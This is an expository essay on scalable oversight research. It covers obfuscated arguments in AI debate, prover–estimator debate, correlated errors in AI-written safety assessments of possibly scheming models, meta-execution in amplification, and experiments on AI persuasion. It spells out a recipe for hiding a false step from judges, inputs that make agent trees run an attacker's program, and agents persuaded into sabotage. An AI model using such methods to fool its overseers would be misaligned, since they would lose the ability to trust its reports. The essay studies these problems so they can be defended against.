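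*AI alignment is a human problem*, by Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues, proposes a research programme on human supervision that draws on the cognitive and social sciences. It would study five bottlenecks: biased and context-sensitive judgement, disagreement about values, limited attention, difficulty reasoning about what would have happened otherwise, and lack of the expertise needed to check answers. Debate already reduces the demand on the judge's attention, because she has to check only a single step. To trust her verdict on that step, developers would need to know which steps people reliably misjudge, and whether trained debaters can steer the debate towards them.

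## Arguments in which no one can find the flaw

A judge who would recognise any flaw still needs someone to point it out. Suppose Bob has run his own simulation of the dam and is sure it would fail with two more metres of water. The report must then be wrong somewhere, but neither he nor Alice knows which of its 2,000 steps is at fault. He can only tell the official that each step has a small chance of being wrong, and whichever step he picks for her to check will almost certainly be correct.

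An obfuscated argument is a long argument for a false conclusion in which neither debater can find the flawed step, though both may know that one exists. An official who reads that the clay samples were dry and approves the report anyway has a different problem, because her own judgement has failed. Training her or choosing a better judge might help. With an obfuscated argument, she may judge every step she sees correctly, so a better judge would help only if that judge could also find the flaw that the debaters missed.

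### The physics debates

In *Debate update*, Barnes and Christiano described experiments in which people debated physics problems before human judges. Some early judges were inattentive or reasoned poorly, so the researchers began accepting only people who answered all five critical-reasoning questions correctly and got at least one easy physics problem wrong. These judges could follow an argument but probably couldn't solve the problems themselves.

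Dishonest debaters found several ways to win, and the researchers changed the rules to stop them. Some debaters dodged questions, so the new rules made each side state explicit claims and then narrowed the debate to one of them. Others used a vague phrase early and chose its meaning later. To prevent this, the opponent could ask what the phrase meant, and the debater's teammate, who had seen only the earlier part of the debate, had to answer. The researchers found no fix for obfuscated arguments.

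In these debates, a debater supported an answer with answers to subquestions, supported those with answers to further subquestions, and so on, so that the argument formed a tree. In one of the published trees, the dishonest answer "It speeds up" followed if the answers to two subquestions were both yes. The trees were about an iceberg, a train on a circular track and a ball on a string, and each contained a mistake. At the early branches, nobody could tell which half of the tree contained the mistake, and there seemed to be no easy way to find it without examining every point.

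An honest debater can know that an answer is wrong without knowing where the argument for it fails, because people often reject a conclusion for reasons that have little to do with the argument they are hearing. Someone who knows that energy is conserved can reject a design for a perpetual-motion machine without working out which force the inventor miscalculated. In the ball-on-a-string debate, the honest debater doubted every part of the opposing argument equally. One reader remarked that a person who knew only that the conclusion was false would have done the same.

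Barnes and Christiano thought that, for every physics question they had studied, debaters could build arguments whose flaws no one could find, but they hadn't systematically tested whether other experts could find them. Their experiments are good evidence that the problem can arise between capable people, but they don't show how often it would arise between AI systems.

### How to hide a flaw from everyone

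A problem about prime numbers shows how a dishonest debater can hide a flaw without knowing where it is. A quick test shows that RSA-2048, a 617-digit number, isn't prime, so it has smaller prime factors, but finding them is extremely hard. A dishonest debater can deny that it has any by picking a number X and claiming that RSA-2048 has no prime factor below X and none above X. At least one of these two claims is false. If X is well chosen, the honest debater doesn't know which, and a reliable way to tell would amount to a way to factor the number.

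Barnes and Christiano doubted that this particular trick would defeat debate, because the honest side could explain that testing whether a number is prime is much easier than factoring it. But they also gave a general recipe. To defend a false claim F, choose a claim A that is about 50 per cent likely to be true, and argue for two things:

- A is true.
- If A is true, then F is true.

In formal logic, the conditional "if A, then F" is false only when A is true and F is false. So exactly one of the two claims is false, and neither side knows which. To defend A, the dishonest debater picks a new claim B that is also about 50 per cent likely and makes two further claims. The first is that B implies A, and the second is that if B implies A, then A is true. If A is true, both of these claims are true. If A is false, exactly one of them is false, and which one depends on whether B is true. The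 debater can split the original conditional and every later claim in the same way. After ten rounds of splitting there are 1,024 claims, and exactly one of them is false. A judge who checked 20 at random would have about a 2 per cent chance of finding it.

More flaws would make the search easier, but not by much. Suppose an argument has 1,000 steps and 5 of them are flawed. If the official checks 20 steps at random, the chance that she finds at least one flaw is

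1 − (980 × 979 × 978 × 977 × 976) / (1,000 × 999 × 998 × 997 × 996) ≈ 0.096,

or about 10 per cent. She would need to check 130 steps to have an even chance and 450 to have a 95 per cent chance. If she began with even odds that the argument was either sound or flawed in this way, 20 successful checks should raise her confidence that it is sound only to about 52.5 per cent.

### Why the judge can't just reject them

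The official could reject every long argument that her chief opponent, Bob, says must contain a flaw he can't locate. This would stop obfuscated arguments, but it would also let Bob defeat any sound argument of the same length just by saying that something in it is probably wrong. If half of the 1,000-step arguments she sees are sound, she will reject those too.

Honest arguments can also look like obfuscated ones. Barnes and Christiano found that both can be long and depend on many steps. They had expanded less than half of two honest argument trees, and each already had about 30 points. In the debaters' largest disagreement over a single point at the end of a branch, one side put the probability near 100 per cent and the other at 96. If an argument needs 30 independent steps and each is 96 per cent likely, the conclusion is only about 29 per cent likely. So a dishonest critic can grant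 that every step is probably right and still claim that the conclusion is probably wrong. To side with the honest debater, the judge would often have to be at least 99 per cent confident about a single step, which Barnes and Christiano thought was probably too much to expect.

An honest debater may also be unable to explain why her own argument deserves trust. She might be sure that she would have noticed any mistake in it because she has solved hundreds of similar problems. The judge lacks that experience, and a debate made up of short, checkable steps gives the debater no good way to convey it.

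The theorem about perfect debaters assumed that they had unlimited computing power and would always find the flaw. For realistic debaters, Barnes and Christiano concluded that a judge can trust an argument only if a random search would probably expose any failure in it. This requires either an argument short enough to search thoroughly, or one so robust that only many flaws together could make its conclusion false. They believed that many important decisions couldn't be justified by either kind of argument.

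Bob might instead try to show that Alice has claimed something she can't know. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* (2024) describes how he could do this in the prime-number example. Bob secretly multiplies two primes and gives the product to a fresh copy of Alice. If the copy confidently says the product has no factor in a range where Bob knows it has one, he has caught her making a claim she couldn't support. But this works only if Bob can invent problems whose answers he knows and that look to Alice like the real ones. For some problems in cryptography, inventing such a problem is as hard as solving one.

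### Prover–estimator debate

In 2025, Jonah Brown-Cohen, Geoffrey Irving and Georgios Piliouras proposed a protocol in which Bob no longer has to find the flaw. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* calls Alice the prover and Bob the estimator. A revision in July 2026, with three more authors, corrected an error in the main theorem. The revised protocol works as follows:

1. Alice answers the question, and Bob gives a probability that the answer is yes.
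2. Alice says whether Bob's probability is too high, too low or about right, and breaks the claim into subclaims.
3. Bob gives probabilities for the subclaims, including how likely they are to be true or false together.
4. The protocol works out what these probabilities imply for the original claim and compares the result with Bob's earlier figure. If they differ in the direction Alice named, she gains in proportion to the gap. If they differ in the other direction, she loses.
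5. Alice picks one subclaim, which becomes the claim for the next round.
6. In the last round the judge decides the claim directly, and the protocol compares her answer with Bob's probability.

Alice also earns a small reward at the start when Bob's opening probability favours her answer. Bob loses whatever she gains, and later rounds are worth more than earlier ones.

An honest Alice can beat a dishonest Bob. Suppose the dam is safe, but Bob gives this a probability of only 20 per cent. Alice says that his figure is too low and offers three sets of soil tests, any two of which would be enough to show that the dam is safe. If Bob admits that each set is 90 per cent likely to be sound, and treats them as independent, his new figures imply that the dam is 97 per cent likely to be safe. Alice is rewarded for the 77-point gap between this and his original figure. Bob can avoid this by understating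 the soil tests as well, but Alice then picks one of them to debate next. Eventually Bob must either give an honest figure or have the judge check his figure, and Alice's reward at that point is large enough to outweigh any earlier losses.

Now suppose Alice is dishonest and has built the argument with 1,024 steps, one of which is false, in such a way that no one, including her, knows which. Bob knows that the conclusion is false, so he gives it a probability of zero. Since he doesn't know where the flaw is, he gives each step a 1,023 in 1,024 chance of being true and says that exactly one is false. Alice may complain that his figure for some step is too low. She will be right 1,023 times out of 1,024 and gain 1/1,024 each time, but the other time she will lose 1,023/1,024, so her average gain is zero. She could do better only if she knew something about where the flaw is.

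The paper proves that for any strategy Alice might use, there is a suitable Bob who needs only somewhat more computing power than she does. His probabilities can be wrong, as long as Alice can't tell them apart from the truth on average. The proof builds this Bob with a procedure that nobody could run in practice, because it needs access to the correct answers, so developers would have to hope that ordinary training finds something similar. The bound on Bob's effort also includes a factor of 2³ᵠ, where q is the number of subclaims in each round, so two subclaims give a factor of 64 and ten give more than a billion.

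### What stability requires

An honest Alice is sure of her reward only if she can answer all her own subquestions and her argument is stable. An argument is ρ-stable if, whenever each subclaim is wrong with probability at most ε, the conclusion changes with probability at most ρε. This must hold for every ε and however the errors are correlated.

In the example of the 99 studies, 66 supported a claim, and at least 17 of those, or about a quarter, had to be wrong to reverse the majority, so ρ is about 4. If each study has a 5 per cent chance of being wrong, the majority has at most about a 19 per cent chance of being wrong, even if the errors all occur together. An argument that needs every one of its 1,000 steps is much less stable. If each step has a 0.1 per cent chance of being wrong and no two steps are ever wrong together, the conclusion is certain to fail, so ρ is 1,000.

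Without stability, Bob could lie about the conclusion while being only slightly wrong about each subclaim, and Alice would have no large error to point to. She could repeatedly split the 1,000 steps in half, so that ρ was only 2 at each level. But an honest Alice's guaranteed average reward is 1/ρ^(d+1), where d is the number of levels, so after ten levels it falls to 1/2,048. Bob must keep a dishonest Alice's gains well below this figure, and the bound on his effort grows with the square of the precision he needs, so the protocol loses its advantage over checking every step.

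The paper proves that if the conditions hold on nearly all questions, Alice will answer nearly all of them correctly once training reaches the equilibrium in which she commits to a strategy and Bob gives his best response. If her arguments are unstable, a good enough Bob can still beat her when she lies, but she may also lose when she tells the truth. The protocol is designed to give up some usefulness in these cases to stay safe.

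Beth Barnes, who ran the physics debates with Christiano, admired the mathematics but didn't think it should change anyone's mind much about obfuscated arguments. In a comment on *Prover-Estimator Debate*, the post by Brown-Cohen and Irving (2025), she wrote that the protocol did not solve her original examples. A judge could always protect herself by ignoring suspicious arguments, but Barnes had wanted a way to tell sound long arguments from obfuscated ones. As she understood the 2025 version, its stability condition excluded any argument in which errors could accumulate, such as a proof that needs all its steps.

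Jacob Pfau, a researcher at AISI, questioned whether the result was so minor. He thought most people who knew about obfuscated arguments would learn something important from it, since it showed that such arguments threatened only the ability to accept true claims. Irving largely agreed with Barnes, and he and Brown-Cohen had already said that their work did not settle whether most questions have stable arguments. They had proved that a stable argument exists when enough independent pieces of evidence support the truth. The revised paper suggests having AI systems write mathematical arguments as proofs that a computer can check, and using prover–estimator debate for questions that rest on many uncertain observations.

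Barnes's objection seems right about the original problem, because the protocol still can't accept a sound argument that is both long and fragile. But the protocol's safety guarantee improves on a debate that an obfuscated argument could win. How much this matters in practice depends on how often honest systems can find stable arguments. Barnes conceded that the honest debaters in her experiments might have done better with more independent lines of evidence. Irving thought that later experiments had been too weak to detect the problem, and both wanted new experiments with human judges.

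The guarantee also depends on Bob knowing roughly what Alice knows. When a commenter asked what would happen if Alice knew where the flaw was and Bob didn't, Irving answered that the two should be the same model or similar ones. A much stronger Alice could make arguments that Bob couldn't defend against. Charlie Steiner raised the case of a judge who always overrates cheerful claims. Alice writes the subclaims, so she could steer Bob into contradicting either the judge or himself. Irving called systematic human bias "a big issue" and said it could make the whole method unsafe.

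### Safety assessments built from many pieces

Sometimes every step in an argument is sound and the mistake lies in how someone combined them. Bowkis and colleagues worry that this could happen under plans to have AI systems research whether their successors are safe. In these plans, one generation of AI systems runs experiments on the next, and people or AI systems combine the results into an overall safety assessment, which is an estimate of the probability that the new system isn't scheming (covertly pursuing a hidden goal). Every study might pass review and be correct within its scope, and the assessment could still be badly wrong.

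Suppose each of ten studies has a 90 per cent chance of giving a reassuring result if the new system is safe and a 30 per cent chance if it is scheming. If the studies are independent and all ten are reassuring, the results are 3¹⁰ = 59,049 times as likely from a safe system as from a scheming one. Someone who began with even odds should then put the chance of scheming at about 1 in 59,000.

But all ten studies may rely on the same theory of why AI models behave as they do. If the theory has a 10 per cent chance of being wrong, and a scheming system would then look as reassuring as a safe one, a safe system is only about ten times as likely as a scheming one to produce these results. The chance of scheming is then about 1 in 11. A hundred more studies based on the same theory would hardly lower it.

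Reviews can fail together in the same way. If ten checks each miss a flaw 10 per cent of the time and their errors are independent, all ten will miss it once in ten billion times. But if they share a blind spot that covers 5 per cent of flaws, all ten will miss at least 5 per cent. As with the panel of 11 officials, testing the checks one at a time wouldn't reveal whether they share a blind spot.

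Comparing them in pairs would help here. Two checks with the shared blind spot would both miss the same flaw about 5.3 per cent of the time, compared with 1 per cent if they were independent. But comparing pairs doesn't always reveal the problem. Three studies might have four equally likely outcomes: all three are wrong, only the first is wrong, only the second is, or only the third is. Each study is then wrong half the time, and any two are both wrong a quarter of the time, as they would be if they were independent. However, all three are wrong together a quarter of the time, rather than the eighth expected from independent studies.

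Human researchers also share assumptions and make mistakes, as Bowkis and colleagues acknowledge, but they give five reasons to expect the errors in AI-written safety research to be harder to catch:

- Training for human approval leaves behind the errors that reviewers are least likely to notice.
- AI systems make mistakes that people wouldn't. For example, one might name a file "scheming_test.py" and so reveal to the model it is testing that this is a test.
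- Copies of one system share their training and parameters, so their errors are more likely to coincide.
- AI systems can produce far more studies, which gives correlations more places to hide.
- Some of their arguments may use concepts that people can't follow at all.

In most sciences, later experiments expose such mistakes. Most nineteenth-century physicists believed that light travelled through an invisible substance called the aether, until experiments and a new theory persuaded them otherwise. But a wrong safety assessment might lead developers to release a dangerous system before anyone finds the mistake. Shared errors could also make a safe system look dangerous, but then the developers would probably keep studying it.

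### Proposed remedies

Bowkis and colleagues consider two main ways to train AI systems to do this work well. One is to train them on similar tasks that people can check, and hope that the skill carries over. A system might learn to predict the results of existing tests of honesty and use what it learned to design better tests. But developers who can't judge the better tests can't measure whether the skill has carried over, so they would need a theory that reliably predicts when it does.

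Some researchers are more hopeful. Pfau, who co-wrote the paper, had written in his exchange with Barnes that experience with current models gave strong reason to expect them to generalise usefully from checkable tasks to looser questions. He saw debate as a way to make this generalisation more reliable. The two positions are compatible, since a skill can carry over well enough to be useful and still leave errors that nobody detects. That would be acceptable for most work, but an assessment used to decide whether to release a system that may be scheming has to meet a higher standard.

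The other approach, scalable oversight, would split the assessment into parts that people can judge. According to the paper, existing methods are probably not ready for this, because they lack a good way to combine correlated, uncertain answers. The paper proposes testing AI systems on sets of events whose outcomes are correlated, and having one team hide errors in a body of research while another tries to find them. The two-team exercise could measure how often checks fail together, but only for the kinds of error that the first team thinks of.

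Another proposal is to replace a large body of research with a few new studies that capture its findings. Developers would score these studies by how well a separate AI system could use them to predict the conclusions of the original research. People could then read everything the assessment relied on. However, if the original conclusions share a mistake, studies that reproduce the mistake will score well. Choosing the most important existing papers instead has a similar drawback, because people would have to trust whoever chose them.

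Prover–estimator debate handles part of this problem. Bob's probabilities can express how the subclaims in one round depend on each other, so he doesn't need to assume that ten studies are independent. But Alice's best way to make a stable argument is to find independent evidence, and somebody has to know that it is independent. Brown-Cohen and Irving leave open whether a human judge could tell whether even three pieces of evidence are independent.

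## Compelling arguments inside amplification

Every agent in an amplification tree reads text and decides what to believe, even though none has a side to defend. If a bad argument convinces one agent, the agent passes its answer to whoever asked the question, who may never see the argument.

### How a bad argument enters the tree

Sometimes the input already contains the compelling argument. The official's question about the dam comes with a 300-page report, and if training selected the report for winning her approval, the agents will read the same passages that would have misled her. Using models that imitate people wouldn't remove the danger because, as Christiano points out, an input that makes a person behave badly would do the same to a competent imitation of that person.

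A tree can also produce bad arguments by itself. Suppose that an agent asks for 200 plans to strengthen the dam, has other agents predict and rate the effects of each, and passes on the plan with the highest rating. The tree has run a best-of-200 search against its own raters, so it favours plans that they overrate, even though nobody meant to deceive anyone. In 2018, Christiano offered $10,000 for the best evidence that his approach to AI safety was doomed. In an entry posted under *Prize for probable problems*, Eric Langlois warned that such searches are easy and tempting to build out of subquestions, and that they fail if people misjudge some of the outcomes.

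A larger tree is more likely to contain an agent misled by a bad argument. If each agent independently has a 1 in 10,000 chance of reading something that misleads it, a tree of 10,000 agents has a 63 per cent chance of containing at least one misled agent. A vote among copies of an agent can correct an error that one copy made by chance, but a compelling argument would persuade the other copies too. If the argument persuades an agent to sabotage the work, that agent can write new arguments to persuade others.

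### From one leaf to the next model

Suppose the official splits her question about the dam, and one of the subquestions is whether the ground is strong enough. The agent that receives it asks a second agent whether the figure on page 212 is right for this clay. The second agent is a leaf of the tree, meaning it answers without asking anyone else. It reads on page 212 that the samples were dry, and that this was the cautious choice because drying opens tiny cracks, so clay in the ground will be stronger. The explanation is false, but the second agent knows little about clay and finds it convincing. It replies that the figure is right and, if anything, too low.

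The agent above compares the figure with the weight of the dam and reports that the ground is strong enough by a wide margin. Its calculation is correct, but it never saw the word "dry". The official gets this answer with a sound one about the flood forecasts, and approves the report. An engineer who read page 212 might have caught the mistake, but the official sees only a summary based on another summary.

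X, the model in training, now learns to give the official's final answer directly, without the subquestions. If many reports contain the same explanation, X may learn to treat dry samples as good evidence about wet ground. When an official asks about another dam in the next round, X can simply answer that the ground is strong. She has no argument to inspect, because X's parameters retain only the conclusion. She could still find the error by asking how wet clay compares with dry clay, if X has learned the right answer to that question elsewhere. Otherwise, experts will rely on the wrong answer when they answer harder questions, and X will learn those answers as well.

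### Meta-execution

Christiano's remedy, first published in 2016, is to keep any agent from seeing a whole persuasive argument. Developers would start with a person, train a model that inherits the person's weaknesses, combine copies of it into a group that is harder to mislead, train a new model on the group's behaviour, and repeat. Each round has to multiply the difficulty of an attack. Twenty rounds that each double the difficulty make an attack about a million times harder, while 20 rounds that each add the original difficulty make it only 21 times harder. The process can remove only the weaknesses that came from people, so developers would have to deal separately with any that the training introduces.

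To combine the copies, Christiano proposed meta-execution, in which agents handle large objects only by asking questions about them. The agents exchange messages made of text and pointers. A pointer stands for another message or agent without showing its contents. An agent can follow a pointer, start a new agent, send another agent a question and read the reply, or finish by answering the question it received. Following a pointer or asking a question uses part of a fixed budget, such as a billion operations for the whole tree, and an agent that asks a question must give some of its own budget to the agent that answers.

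In the dam example, an agent might receive the message "Does C follow from A and B?", where each letter is a pointer. A is the passage on page 212, B is a calculation of the dam's weight, and C is the claim that the ground will hold. Without opening A, the agent asks what it measures ("the strength of clay"), what state the clay was in ("dry"), and what state C is about ("wet"). It then asks whether the strength of dry clay is a safe guide to the strength of wet clay, and an agent that has never seen the report says no. Other agents have to read pieces of page 212 to answer the questions about A, but each piece is only a few words long, and the story about cracks never reaches the agent making the decision.

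The report's author can no longer choose the words that this agent reads. To mislead it, the author has to write a text that causes other agents to write misleading messages, which Christiano hopes is considerably harder. But this protection fails if nobody asks about the state of the clay, because the agents can then answer every question truthfully and still approve the dam.

Christiano considers a kind of argument that would defeat the method no matter how many times developers repeated it. The argument convinces an agent. An outline of how the agent became convinced also seems right to it, as does an outline of how it checked the first outline, and so on. Christiano found it very hard to think of a plainly wrong argument like this, and he wasn't sure such an argument should be called unreasonable. But a false belief that everyone shares could produce one. For example, if every agent thinks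 that drying weakens clay, the argument "the dry samples were strong, so the wet ground is stronger" will look right at every level of outline.

He also expected that some questions could not be broken into smaller parts. A person may answer a question in twenty seconds without being able to explain the answer, and an attacker could build an argument that depends on the least reliable intuitions. Christiano spent a summer trying meta-execution in a programming project and came away more optimistic about it. He later added to his proposal that the basic approach still seemed plausible, but that meta-execution could not work on its own.

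### How small the pieces must be

Christiano sketched a way to measure whether splitting a question makes it safer. He defined the complexity of a question Q as

k(Q) = −log μ(Q),

where μ(Q) is now the probability that someone with no bad intentions, picking questions at random in various ways, would pick Q. Rare questions are therefore complex. He hoped that the simplest question able to mislead a person is more complex than the simplest questions that people can't split any further. If so, a group can break any dangerous question into pieces that are all too simple to be dangerous.

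This requires subquestions to be simpler than the questions they come from. Suppose that half of the time, the person picks a random question and then picks one of the N subquestions that arise in answering it. If a subquestion Q′ can arise from questions Q₁, Q₂ and so on, then μ(Q′) is at least

(μ(Q₁) + μ(Q₂) + …) / 2N.

The subquestion "Were the samples wet or dry?" could come up for dams, tunnels and buildings. If it arises from 100 equally likely questions with 16 subquestions each, it is at least about three times (100/32) as likely as any one of them, and so simpler. If it arises from only ten, the ratio is 10/32, which doesn't guarantee that it is simpler. A good subquestion must therefore leave out enough detail that nobody could easily guess the larger question. Christiano was sure that this was not the right definition of complexity and expected others to improve on it.

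He was fairly confident that a careful person would be safe with 10⁸ (100 million) questions and not at all confident about 10³⁰, and he didn't know where between them the attacks would begin. A vocabulary of 10,000 words gives roughly the smaller number of two-word phrases and the larger number of seven-word phrases. Testing the entire smaller set is just about possible, since at 30 seconds a question it would take about 400 people a year.

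Such a test can find only the failures that testers recognise. If a phrase misleads both the agent and the testers, the testers will record the agent's wrong answer as correct. Testers can at least look up the right answer more easily when the question is short and factual, which is often impossible with a ten-page argument.

### What agents lose when they see less

The commenter William_S won $2,000 in Christiano's contest for a post that named two versions of the proposal. In high-bandwidth oversight, the overseer has between 15 minutes and a day to study a task and can read as much of it as time allows. In low-bandwidth oversight, the overseer accepts only inputs from a limited set and passes anything larger along unread, so developers could replace the overseer with a table of their answers to every possible input. William_S concluded that anyone who doubts that a large enough group of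 these tables could do a task should also doubt that low-bandwidth oversight could.

In Wei Dai's example, a person who has learned French can translate a sentence after reading all of it, but usually can't explain how. If every agent sees only a word or two, the translation gets worse, and after enough rounds of splitting, the system may retain no knowledge of French and only be able to suggest consulting a dictionary. An experienced engineer looking over a page of drilling records may also sense that something is wrong before she can say what. Low-bandwidth agents can't use abilities like these unless somebody first works out how to express them in small questions.

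Christiano accepted this loss. He hoped that a group of limited agents could still reason its way to almost anything, and could learn to consult human experts when it lacked their skills. The group would then have to decide how far to trust the experts, but he thought it helpful to separate that problem from training a safe system. He also had some evidence that small inputs can be enough. He played three rounds of a game in which two debaters disagreed about what a picture showed. They defended their claims with simpler ones, such as that an animal had pointed ears, until they disagreed about a single pixel, which the judge could look at. He thought the honest debater could win quite easily.

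Pictures suit this method because every claim about them eventually depends on pixels that anyone can check. Judgements about ethics, or about whether an assistant is really being helpful, may have no equivalent basic facts to check. Dai won the largest prize, $5,000, for a discussion of whether a system could learn to be corrigible from small pieces. He compared the problem to translation, since people may recognise helpful behaviour only when they see the whole situation. Hubinger thought a low-bandwidth overseer probably couldn't compete with other ways of building AI systems.

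High-bandwidth oversight avoids much of this loss, but it lets agents read arguments long enough to mislead them. William_S suggested that it might still work for limited tasks over a limited time.

### A tree that runs someone else's program

Langlois won $3,000 for an objection that applies even if no agent can be misled. A system is Turing-complete if it can carry out any computation given suitable instructions and enough time and memory. Meta-execution appears to be Turing-complete, since one pointer can hold the data and another can track the current position in it. An attacker might therefore be able to write an input that makes the tree run a program of their choice, even though each agent only answers a harmless question.

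The dam report might end with an appendix titled "Procedure for assessing the foundation", containing thousands of instructions to look up one entry, compare it with another and move to a third. An agent asked to compare two numbers does so correctly, but none of the agents can see that the entries together form a program that will output "safe" whatever the ground is like.

Langlois acknowledged that a Turing-complete framework doesn't make every agent built in it Turing-complete. He argued that useful ones would be, drawing on computer security, where systems often turn out to be more programmable than their designers intended. On ordinary processors, a single instruction for copying data is enough to carry out any computation. In an attack known as return-oriented programming, an intruder who can't add code to a program controls the order in which its existing fragments run, which is often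 enough to make them do anything. He also credited William Saunders with the point that developers may have to accept that harmful inputs exist and hope that they are hard to find, but agents who see very little are also less able to notice such an input when it arrives.

This shows that dangerous inputs probably exist, but not how hard it is to find one. An agent could also assess the appendix instead of obeying it. But engineers often have good reasons to follow a procedure in a report, so refusing to follow any procedure would make the tree much less useful. When Christiano awarded the prize, he described the objection as a reason to think security amplification is harder than it might seem.

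Christiano described a case in which harmless steps add up to a harmful computation without an attacker. One agent asks what the user wants and receives a description of the user's values. Another asks which action is best according to that description. Both questions sound sensible, but together they make the tree pursue a fixed and possibly mistaken description, and it no longer has a reason to let the user correct it. Christiano concluded that the people in the tree would need more than good sense to prevent this. They would have to understand which kinds of question have this effect.

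### Safe parts and unsafe wholes

Yudkowsky made a more general objection in a critique that MIRI, an AI alignment research institute, published in 2018 with Christiano's replies. He began with the philosopher John Searle's Chinese room, in which a man follows written rules for handling Chinese symbols. To people outside, the room appears to understand Chinese, though the man understands none of it. Yudkowsky argued that good intentions can fail to carry over to a whole system in the same way. The man can't use his taste in food to choose from a Chinese menu, because he doesn't know that he is ordering food.

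Christiano described a group of people who each work for a single day and pass questions along, with nobody seeing the overall picture. Yudkowsky called this a "Chinese Room Bureaucracy". He asked how people who could learn algebra in a day, but no more, would invent an advanced method for training neural networks. He thought they could do it only by operating a larger program that they didn't understand, in which case their decency would not influence what the program did. If that program searched for whatever earned the workers' approval, he expected it to find ways to manipulate them.

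Christiano replied that he wasn't claiming that a system is safe whenever its parts are. In his view, systems become dangerous because something in them optimises for the wrong thing. He hoped to start with weak agents that don't do this, combine them into more capable systems without introducing that kind of optimisation, and repeat the process. He agreed that well-meaning agents could still carry out a harmful search, which would put developers "back to square one". He thought the real disagreement was over how far people can split up intellectual work, and he proposed settling it with experiments on simple tasks.

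In his reply, Christiano supplies the extra assumption that Yudkowsky asked for, but developers would still need a way to tell when combining agents has introduced a harmful search. In the dam example, the agent that rated 200 plans started such a search by asking for the best plan. A rule against such requests would prevent this, but Christiano also wants amplification to match systems that gain their abilities by searching. Neither he nor Yudkowsky had experimental results to show whether a tree can avoid harmful searches and still match those systems.

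### Exposure in amplification and in debate

When X learns by imitation, the arguments in amplification are less strongly selected for persuasiveness than those a judge sees in debate. Debaters earn rewards for statements that win, whereas X learns to reproduce answers that an expert and her helpers put together, whether or not the answers are persuasive. Under imitation, strongly selected arguments can reach the agents only through the input or through searches that the tree runs.

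This advantage disappears if developers instead reward X for answers that a tree of evaluators approves. Training then favours any bad answers the evaluators accept, and no opponent points out what is wrong with them. Dai raised this concern about plans to use reinforcement learning for amplification, because an evaluator might have many kinds of flaw that X could exploit.

How much a judge reads depends more on the version of debate or amplification than on which of the two is used. The judge in the original debate proposal reads the whole exchange, and an expert in high-bandwidth amplification may read for a day. With cross-examination, the debate judge only has to assess a single step, which is close to what a low-bandwidth agent sees. But a debate needs only one such judgement, while an amplification tree may need thousands. If any single mistake would spoil the final answer, 1,000 agents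 with independent errors would each have to be wrong less than about once in 100,000 times to match a debate judge who is wrong once in 100.

Work from 2025 and 2026 still splits up questions, but mostly for other purposes. Prover–estimator debate splits them to guard against obfuscated arguments, which affect amplification too. Its judge sees only the last claim, much as a low-bandwidth agent would, but the prover chooses that claim to win. Bowkis and colleagues consider splitting up safety assessments but doubt that existing methods are ready. Meta-execution itself has attracted little attention. Someone who searched LessWrong for it and for security amplification found one passing reference to either in three years.

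## Experiments on what human and model judges accept

Researchers have begun to measure what judges accept by giving them arguments on set questions and recording their verdicts. The experiments described here did not train the arguer on those verdicts. They show how people and models respond to arguments that current systems write when asked to persuade. Arguments selected over thousands of rounds would be a harder test for judges.

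### How persuasive AI systems are

In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), AI systems and people competed to change strangers' minds in text chats. Each participant rated their agreement with a British policy stance from 0 to 100, chatted with a persuader for about 14 minutes, and rated it again. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who chose the issues and had about eight hours of paid preparation. They raised agreement by 8.3 points more than a chat about an unrelated subject did. The AI systems raised it by a further 4.6 points.

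Most of the debaters returned for eight hours of coaching with a tool that showed them what the AI would have written in their place, but they still trailed it by 4.1 points. The gap closed only when the researchers made the AI write replies as short and as slow as the debaters' own. Without these limits, the AI's replies averaged 294 words, compared with 54 for the debaters. The limits also cut the number of checkable claims it made per conversation from about 37 to about 12. Across 13 groups of persuaders, the number of claims accounted for 89 per cent of the variation in persuasiveness, while the number of accurate claims accounted for only 75 per cent.

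Five to ten months later, the AI's influence had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9. This fading does little to protect oversight, because an official approves or rejects a report on the day she reads it.

None of this shows that people accept falsehoods. Policy questions have no established correct answer to check against, so someone who moved towards a stance may have done so for good reasons. Persuasiveness can also raise both the share of true claims that a judge finds compelling (a, in the earlier formula) and the share of false ones (b). If a better persuader raises a from 50 to 90 per cent and b from 5 to 9 per cent, a compelling argument is as informative as before, because a is still ten times b.

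Part of the study does bear on b. Participants' sense that their partner had lied or made things up was almost unrelated to how many of the partner's claims were inaccurate (a correlation of 0.05). Accurate and inaccurate claims were also associated with similarly large changes of opinion. Hackenburg and colleagues didn't vary accuracy at random, so other differences between conversations could explain some of this. But the results suggest that people who hear one side in a short conversation do little to filter out false claims.

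### One adviser or two

Measuring b directly requires questions with known answers. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* used 121 claims about COVID-19 that experts had checked against scientific papers. The 68 judges said whether a claim was true, took part in three rounds of debate or consultancy with GPT-4o, and then answered again.

The consultant changed the judge's mind 75 per cent of the time when the consultant was right and the judge had started out wrong, and 51 per cent of the time when the consultant was wrong and the judge had started out right. So if a judge's first answer was as likely to be right as wrong, and the consultant changed her mind, she should be only about 60 per cent confident in her new answer.

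Judges' accuracy rose from 63.2 to 70.1 per cent over the 448 debate sessions and fell from 61.4 to 60.0 per cent over the 448 consultancy sessions. Much of the difference arose because judges more often kept answers that were already right in debate. Judges with mainstream views about the pandemic switched from a right answer to a wrong one in 8.6 per cent of debate sessions, compared with 22.9 per cent of consultancy sessions.

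The researchers recruited equal numbers of mainstream and sceptical judges to see whether debate helps people with strong prior beliefs. Debate's advantage over consultancy was 15.2 points for the mainstream judges and 4.7 for the sceptics, though the smaller figure could easily be due to chance. But the two groups started with nearly the same accuracy, so their general views did little to predict which specific claims they would get wrong. The study is therefore a weaker test of whether debate helps people with entrenched false beliefs than its design suggests.

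It also measured how well judges knew their own reliability, using the Brier score, the average squared gap between a judge's stated confidence and the outcome. Lower scores are better. Judges scored 0.231 after debate and 0.335 after consultancy. A judge who always stated 50 per cent confidence would score 0.25, which is better than the judges did after consultancy.

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) found a similar pattern with a stronger arguer, Claude Opus 4.5, and 507 people in five conditions. The questions covered ten little-known scientific and technological subjects, such as the history of supersonic aircraft. Each debate set a true statement against a false one, and about half of the judges began with a false belief about the general subject. Accuracy rose from 41.3 to 57.6 per cent among people who read a debate. Among those who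 heard a single consultant, accuracy went from 51.3 to 48.8 per cent, a change that could easily be due to chance.

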